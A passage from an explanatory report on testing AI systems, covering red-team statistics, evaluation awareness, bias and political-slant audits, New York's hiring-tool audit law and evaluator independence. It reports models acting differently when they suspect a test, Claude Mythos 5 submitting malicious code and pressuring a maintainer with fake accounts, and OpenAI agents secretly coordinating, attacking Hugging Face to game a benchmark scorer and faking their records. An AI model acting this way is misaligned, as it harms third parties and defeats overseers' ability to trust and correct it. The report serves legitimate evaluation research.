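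The detailed accounts also come from the companies. NIST and AISI confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies' posts. Even the report of AISI's favourable verdict on OpenAI's safeguards comes from OpenAI. Neither company gives the number of unsuccessful attacks, so readers cannot tell how hard the testers had to search.

The effort needed to find a flaw is one of the more useful things a red team can report. The British government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, although protection varied between companies. A reader who knew only that every system had failed would have missed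 a large improvement. But several hours is still not long for a determined attacker with comparable skills.

### Rare successes and clean results

Suppose an attack works on only 0.5% of tries. If the tries are independent, the probability that it works at least once in 200 tries is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. After 600 tries the probability is about 95%. A red team that tries this attack only 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success at all, and may wrongly cross the attack off its list.

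Warnings and bans change this calculation. If each failed try has a 5% chance of leading to a permanent ban, the probability that the attacker ever succeeds falls to about 9%. An attacker who can open new accounts gets another chance with each one. When a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and nobody can ban them.

Testers need a different calculation to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. Suppose they draw 300 requests at random from the kind the system will receive, and it handles all of them properly. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the system would handle all 300 properly about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. At that rate, the system would fail about 10,000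 times in a million uses.

As a shortcut, the upper bound after a clean result is about 3 divided by the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

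The bound also holds only if the graders notice every failure. If they miss half, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2% even after 300 apparently clean tests. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally gets an office's opening hours wrong, but 300 tests are far too few for one that might wrongly tell people they have no right to appeal.

### Why attacks are not a sample of ordinary use

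The 1% upper bound holds only if the 300 requests are a representative sample. A red team's requests are far from representative, because testers choose ones they expect to cause trouble. If 30 of 300 attacks succeed, that does not mean the system fails 10% of its ordinary users, most of whom never attack it. If all 300 attacks fail, the 1% bound does not apply to ordinary users, who send different requests, or to the next attacker, who may try something the team did not think of.

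*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how badly hand-picked prompts can predict ordinary behaviour. The prompts came from real use, and OpenAI keeps them as tests because they made earlier models misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which some kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release. The hand-picked prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as a coin toss would, while a random sample of earlier conversations, which the new model answered afresh, did so in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the researchers were assessing their own method, but the difference is large.

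A red team's failure to find a problem is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose half of all systems of a certain kind have a serious flaw. If a team would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that this system has one from 50% to about 17%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. A vendor could truthfully say after either exercise that outside experts tested the system and found no serious problems.

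To judge what a red team's failure to find problems shows, a reader needs to know the team's skills, time and access, and preferably whether the same team found flaws in similar systems. AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, so if they put the same effort into a new one and failed, that would mean a good deal. The same failure by a team with no record of finding flaws would be much less reassuring. The developer or customer can also plant a few flaws and count how many the team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

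### When the model suspects a test

A clean result is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and evaluation awareness has become common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these, an alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of runs considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

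Evaluation awareness matters most in tests like this one, which measure what a model will do by its own choice. If a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking, a test that it recognises will not reveal the problem. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 300 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. Only the other 12 tests show how it acts when it has no suspicion, and 12 clean results put an upper bound of about 22% on its rate of misbehaviour, compared with 1% if all 300 counted. This count is pessimistic, because a model may consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or may notice the test and behave the same anyway.

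Evaluators therefore need to know how much awareness changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own automated audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% is not comparable with AISI's 96%, which includes runs where the thought of being tested may have had no effect. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

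Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in a test environment that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

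Other results point the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with real use at OpenAI, looking at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for. A model may ignore a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle, even though it would have stopped in real work.

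Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true purpose shifted the results a long way in one direction, and telling them a false purpose shifted the results a long way in the other. This fits with peralice's finding, since the line added in that experiment mentioned what the benchmark measures as well as that it was a benchmark. What a model infers about the testers' aims may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. If so, evaluators cannot assume that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is.

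### More realistic tests and records of real use

One response to the problem is to build tests that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it and removes identifying details. It then deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. Graders count how often the new replies show each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same count on real conversations to check how well the first count predicted the model's behaviour.

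GPT-5.2 could not tell these replayed conversations from real ones. When OpenAI asked it to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It gave that label to almost 100% of conventional tests, such as coding benchmarks.

The forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but some were much worse. For example, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator and present this to the user as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than guessing that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The forecasts did better where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

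Replaying conversations cannot replace red-teaming, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker may know how to trigger. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers need to know how a model behaves in actual use to check that a test is realistic or that a signal detects evaluation awareness. OpenAI has that information for everyday chat, but nobody has many records of models with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and collecting them would mean giving models that opportunity.

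Evaluators can also study records of real use, which avoids the problem of recognisable tests because the situations are real. OpenAI discovered that one forecast was 21 times too low by checking real conversations. But such a check finds failures only after users have met them, and outsiders rarely have the records. They can replay public collections of conversations instead. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. A government department that keeps its chatbot's conversations could run this kind of check without relying on the vendor's figures, if privacy rules allow it.

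Developers increasingly combine these methods. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has weaknesses. Apollo Research wants evaluators inside the companies partly because of evaluation awareness.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its hacking tests internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs in July 2026 the agents acted against real people. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened its control of internet access and begun to monitor such tests as they run. Other cybersecurity tests reached real organisations'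 systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet and they broke into outside systems. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents, because Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts that involved internet access.

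A model that believes it is in a simulation may have an excuse for behaving badly there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in a simulated setting to test that excuse. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

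## Bias audits and the different things bias means

Bias seldom shows in a single answer, whereas a red team can often demonstrate a problem with one, such as working instructions for a poison. A company may have good reasons for rejecting a particular applicant, and only a comparison with other applicants reveals that it rejects people with certain names more often. Bias auditors therefore compare many outputs, and their findings depend on which outputs they compare.

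### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean unequal outcomes for groups of people, such as when a model recommends men for interviews more often than equally qualified women. It can mean stereotyped or demeaning content, such as reference letters that describe women as kind and men as decisive. It can also mean political slant, such as when a model writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for its opponent.

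A system can pass a test for one kind of bias and fail a test for another. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to recommend decisions on claims and to draft letters to claimants. The model may recommend payment for the same share of men and women, yet draft letters that assume every woman is a carer and every man a breadwinner. An audit of the decisions would find nothing wrong. Auditing the letters as well would still not show how the model explains a disputed tax reform when asked.

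Even two tests of unequal outcomes can give different results for the same model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models screen invented job applicants. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, showed no significant difference between applicants with Black and White names, but its acceptance rate was 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. A vendor could truthfully say that the model had passed an audit for racial bias, even though it favored women.

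### The parity gap and the impact ratio

Two measures of unequal outcomes are common. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), an experiment on the resources auditors need, defines the demographic parity gap as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a yes-or-no decision, the average is the share of people who get a yes. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate.

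Suppose a model selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 42 of 200 from group B. The rates are 30% and 21%, so

parity gap = 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points,

impact ratio = 0.21/0.30 = 0.70.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, and this model's ratio is below that threshold.

The gap between two selection rates and their ratio can give different impressions of the same decisions. In a well-known 2004 experiment, which Gao and colleagues recount, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with White names about 50% more often than those with Black names. Few applicants in either group got a call, so the gap was only 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio was about 0.67. If an employer instead selected 90% of one group and 75% of another, the gap would be 15 points, but the ratio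 would be 0.83, which satisfies the rule of thumb.

Neither number alone proves discrimination. One reason is chance. The standard error of the 9-point gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.21 × 0.79/200) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points, so the gap is only about two standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 17.5 points, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. The figures fit a serious disparity and also a trivial one. An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some gaps by luck. In ten independent comparisons between groups that the model treats identically, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is about 40%.

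The groups may also differ in ways that matter to the decision. Here are the same 400 applicants, divided by the job they applied for:

| | Clerical jobs | Management jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| **Group B** | 18 of 40 (45%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

For each job, the model selects both groups at the same rate. The whole 9-point gap arises because a larger share of group B applied for the jobs that are harder to get.

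A disparity that remains after both checks may still be lawful. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York State law lets an employer defend a practice as a business necessity if no less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose. Equal selection rates don't show that a system is unbiased, either. If group B's applicants were better qualified, a model that selected both groups at the same rate would be holding group B to a higher standard.

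### Changing only the name

Auditors can rule out differences in qualifications by inventing equally qualified applicants. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real American job advertisements and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time, and decided whether to offer a telephone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, and a further comparison of men and women used 48,048.

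Only the pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other show whether it favoured one group. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A large experiment with human recruiters at 108 big American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

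None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. They had results on sex for 12 of the newer models, ten of which favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black or female applicants would have passed every newer model.

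The four-fifths rule would probably have missed most of these gaps too. Even Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gap would satisfy the rule if the model accepted more than 29% of the women. A paired test with tens of thousands of cases can detect differences far smaller than the rule was meant to catch, but whether a half-point difference matters is a legal and moral question.

One drawback of the design is that the models gave one-word answers to a fixed instruction, with extended reasoning switched off in the GPT-5 models, while a real screening tool may rank or score people and give reasons. Another is that the set of models ends in April 2026, so it includes none of the strongest models of late 2026.

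Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, came closer to real recruitment by asking models for several outputs about the same person. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, while names, pronouns, club memberships and some descriptive words changed. Five models estimated a salary for each version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

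All five models estimated higher salaries for men on average, by 1% to 3%. This result and the earlier finding that newer models favour women can both be right, because the tasks differ and the résumés in the salary study differed in more than the name. The male versions described a "technical lead", for example, and the female versions a "people manager". Results for DeepSeek models also went in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted women for interviews 2.1 points more often in the study by Gao and colleagues, while the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues used gave men higher salaries.

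Keita and colleagues separated the effect of gendered descriptive words from that of names, titles and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four models in two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior expert. "Male" descriptive words raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four. The models' written recommendations called women warm more often and forceful less often. Most of this apparent stereotyping disappeared when the researchers discounted words the models had copied from the résumés. Changing several cues at once makes an audit more realistic but makes it harder to tell what caused the result.

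### Auditing open-ended text

Auditors can't measure stereotypes with a selection rate, so they need another method. One early solution was to ask a model questions about a text that doesn't give enough information to answer them. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which researchers at New York University published in 2022, describes a situation with two people and asks which of them did something. For example, a question in this style might say that a young man and an old man were at a bank and one of them could not work the cash machine. The right answer to "Who had trouble?" is that the text does not say. A model that repeatedly picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Other versions add a fact that identifies the person, so a model cannot score well by always declining to answer.

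BBQ is easy to mark, but it shows little about what a model does in ordinary work, because a model can learn to recognise a question about stereotypes and still act on them elsewhere. Keita and colleagues cite research in which models that passed explicit tests of this kind still showed stereotypes when they compared two candidates. They also cite a comparison of three tasks in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and strongest in advice on salary negotiations.

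Auditors who examine longer texts usually send a model two requests that differ in one respect, such as a name or a political side, and compare the replies. A second model grades the replies, as in some capability benchmarks. This grader makes mistakes and may have a slant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political stance, shows some reasonable precautions. Three models scored each text without being told which model had written it, the study used the median score, and people checked a sample. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls its results only directional, because its grader and the model that produced its training examples were both versions of Claude.

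### Political slant

Political slant is the hardest of the three meanings to test, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for it in autumn 2025. At the time, the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025) and had announced Unbiased AI Principles for models that federal agencies buy.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 American topics. The questions on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower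 is better.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, though. If one in 100 did, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political replies. OpenAI gave results only for its own models, so readers cannot use them to compare companies.

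Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models from five companies. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair has requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay favouring Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay favouring Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records whether a reply acknowledges the opposing view and whether the model refuses.

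| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

OpenAI's test compares each answer with an ideal of objectivity, while Anthropic's compares a model's two answers with each other. A model that argues strongly for whichever side the user prefers could score very well on Anthropic's test but lose marks on OpenAI's for amplifying the user's views.

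Both tests are first-party where they cover the testing company's own models, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in how its rivals scored. Its own models scored just below the top, and it published the requests and the grader's instructions so that others could repeat the work. It also disclosed that the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

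The choice of grader matters more than it first appears from Anthropic's figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But if two graders each picked 90% of pairs at random to call even-handed, they would still agree 82% of the time. The two models differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

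Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) later reused the grading method in *Clash of Languages*, an independent study in which 11 models argued for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. The main grader judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change had the worst results, and on these topics all 11 models leaned the same way. When graders from three companies marked the same pairs, the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That 11-point range is larger than the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Anthropic's test. The graders did agree on which topics were worst, so comparisons within one study are safer to rely on than a single percentage.

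Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the model's own arguments for and against. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so an English-only test may be a poor guide to what a Spanish or Arabic speaker will read. But 88% of the total variation was between passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language, mainly because the researchers worded their requests differently. A single striking answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's general slant.

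### What a good score can miss: Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a hard case for these tests. In results Anthropic published in November 2025, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above both Claude models, and almost never refused a request. Yet four months earlier, the Grok account on the social network X had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model. Campaigners have complained about the US government's use of Grok.

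The score and the posts are compatible because Anthropic's test covers only single exchanges, in which the user makes one short request on a political topic and the model replies once. The test cannot detect political remarks that a model makes when nobody has raised politics, or a slant that grows over a long conversation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tests for some of this by having models role-play over several turns.

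The score also describes only the system that Anthropic tested, which included xAI's standing instructions for Grok. Changing those instructions can alter Grok's political behaviour overnight, even if the model stays the same. The same caution applies to Claude, because customers who use it through the programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values.

A model can also be even-handed without being accurate. If it supported both sides with invented statistics of equal quality, the two essays would match, whereas it might lose marks for declining to invent evidence for the weaker side of a factual dispute.

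Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences. They matched subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to praise and criticise each one. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but refused a "blanket attack" on Islam. Their sentiment consistency score measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair, and their helpfulness consistency score measures how fully the model does what the user asked.

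| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the leading models tested, and Grok 4.3 had the worst, so "Is Grok biased?" is too vague a question to answer with a test score. All the models look much less balanced on this test than on Anthropic's, because a grader with a list of 38 manipulation techniques finds more faults than Anthropic's grader, which looks for similar depth and effort.

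These measures have weaknesses too. GPT-5.5 graded the replies and was also one of the models tested, although other graders ranked the models in the same order. Helpfulness consistency is an average over single replies, so it can miss unequal treatment of the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both sides.

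A developer can also train for a good score. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 requests with similar criteria. Its average on the two measures rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, higher than that of every leading model. The improvement carried over to other tests, so the model had learned more than how to answer these questions.

### New York's mandatory audits

New York City has tried to make bias audits compulsory through Local Law 144, which its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce in July 2023. The law applies to private employers and city agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the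 results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

The law covers only unequal outcomes and does not require an auditor to read what a model writes about people. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The data normally come from the tool's actual use. They may be pooled across several employers and kinds of job, which can create or hide gaps like the one in the clerical and management example.

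Employers choose their own auditors, and vendors may commission audits of their own tools. The city does not approve auditors in advance. An auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. An audit fee apparently does not count as such an interest, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client.

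Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool because of a bad audit result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the tool gives a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said that the law did not apply to them. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for a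 written opinion on each candidate, and treats it as one factor among several, may well fall outside the law.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but the published results may look better than is typical. Auditors told another research team that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Publishing a low ratio can give evidence to someone who wants to sue, so an employer's lawyers may prefer to risk a fine.

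Even a published ratio can mislead if many applicants do not state their race or sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits and showed that, after allowing for missing data, tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 51 of 200 in group B, a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 10 of another 100 applicants who gave no details. If those 100 were split equally between the groups and all 10 selected were in group A, the true rates would be 28% and 20.4%, and the ratio would be 0.73. The city does not let auditors fill such gaps by guessing applicants' race or sex.

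Enforcement was also weak. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the department told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had also received few complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests one reason. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone line, and 75% of the calls about these tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

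The comptroller also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems. The comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective, and the department agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

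Connecticut and Illinois have taken different approaches from New York. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, that requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require audits. Courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

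## What makes an evaluator independent, and what access the work needs

New York City lets the vendor of a hiring tool choose and pay the tool's auditor, within some limits. The developer of a frontier model usually also decides how much of the model an evaluator sees, and often which questions the evaluator may investigate and which findings other people can read.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who decides what it tests and who controls its report. Evaluators are often independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish, and a paid consultant may be free to choose what to test.

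### The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the only outside inquiry, for which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

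They were there because OpenAI agreed to it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident fell outside California's reporting law, which covers a narrow class of events such as deaths and injuries. Developers can also choose between evaluators. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, and that on the same day it had promised wide access to the group that investigated OpenAI.

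METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. METR could not spend this on anything else, but it made the investigators dependent on OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so that they could get through them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and some of the agents on the message board were running on the same model. The investigators found mistakes in Sol's work, some of them only after some time, and they expect that others remain.

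The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had already publicly suggested for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

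The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant no outsider could put the model back in a similar situation and see what changed its behaviour.

OpenAI also selected the evidence. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a much broader set. They checked that set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the set for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, and the investigators revised their report significantly after each return.

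OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30. METR was free to state whether anything important was missing, and says nothing was, except where the report notes it. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging others from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

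This was third-party work, but it was not fully independent, because OpenAI helped to choose the questions and could cut parts of the report. It still produced unflattering findings. For example, agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained steps that they had successfully faked. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did during those weeks. The investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's security or its fixes, so their findings don't show that the security was adequate or that the fixes will work.

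### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the negotiations.

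The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially with embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. These evaluators may learn how a company trains its models and later work for a rival. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, since a company can't undo the leak of a training method. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risks. For example, if a new training method makes a model much more capable, an evaluator may be unable to explain the danger without describing the method.

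Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports until those evaluators understand its models. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

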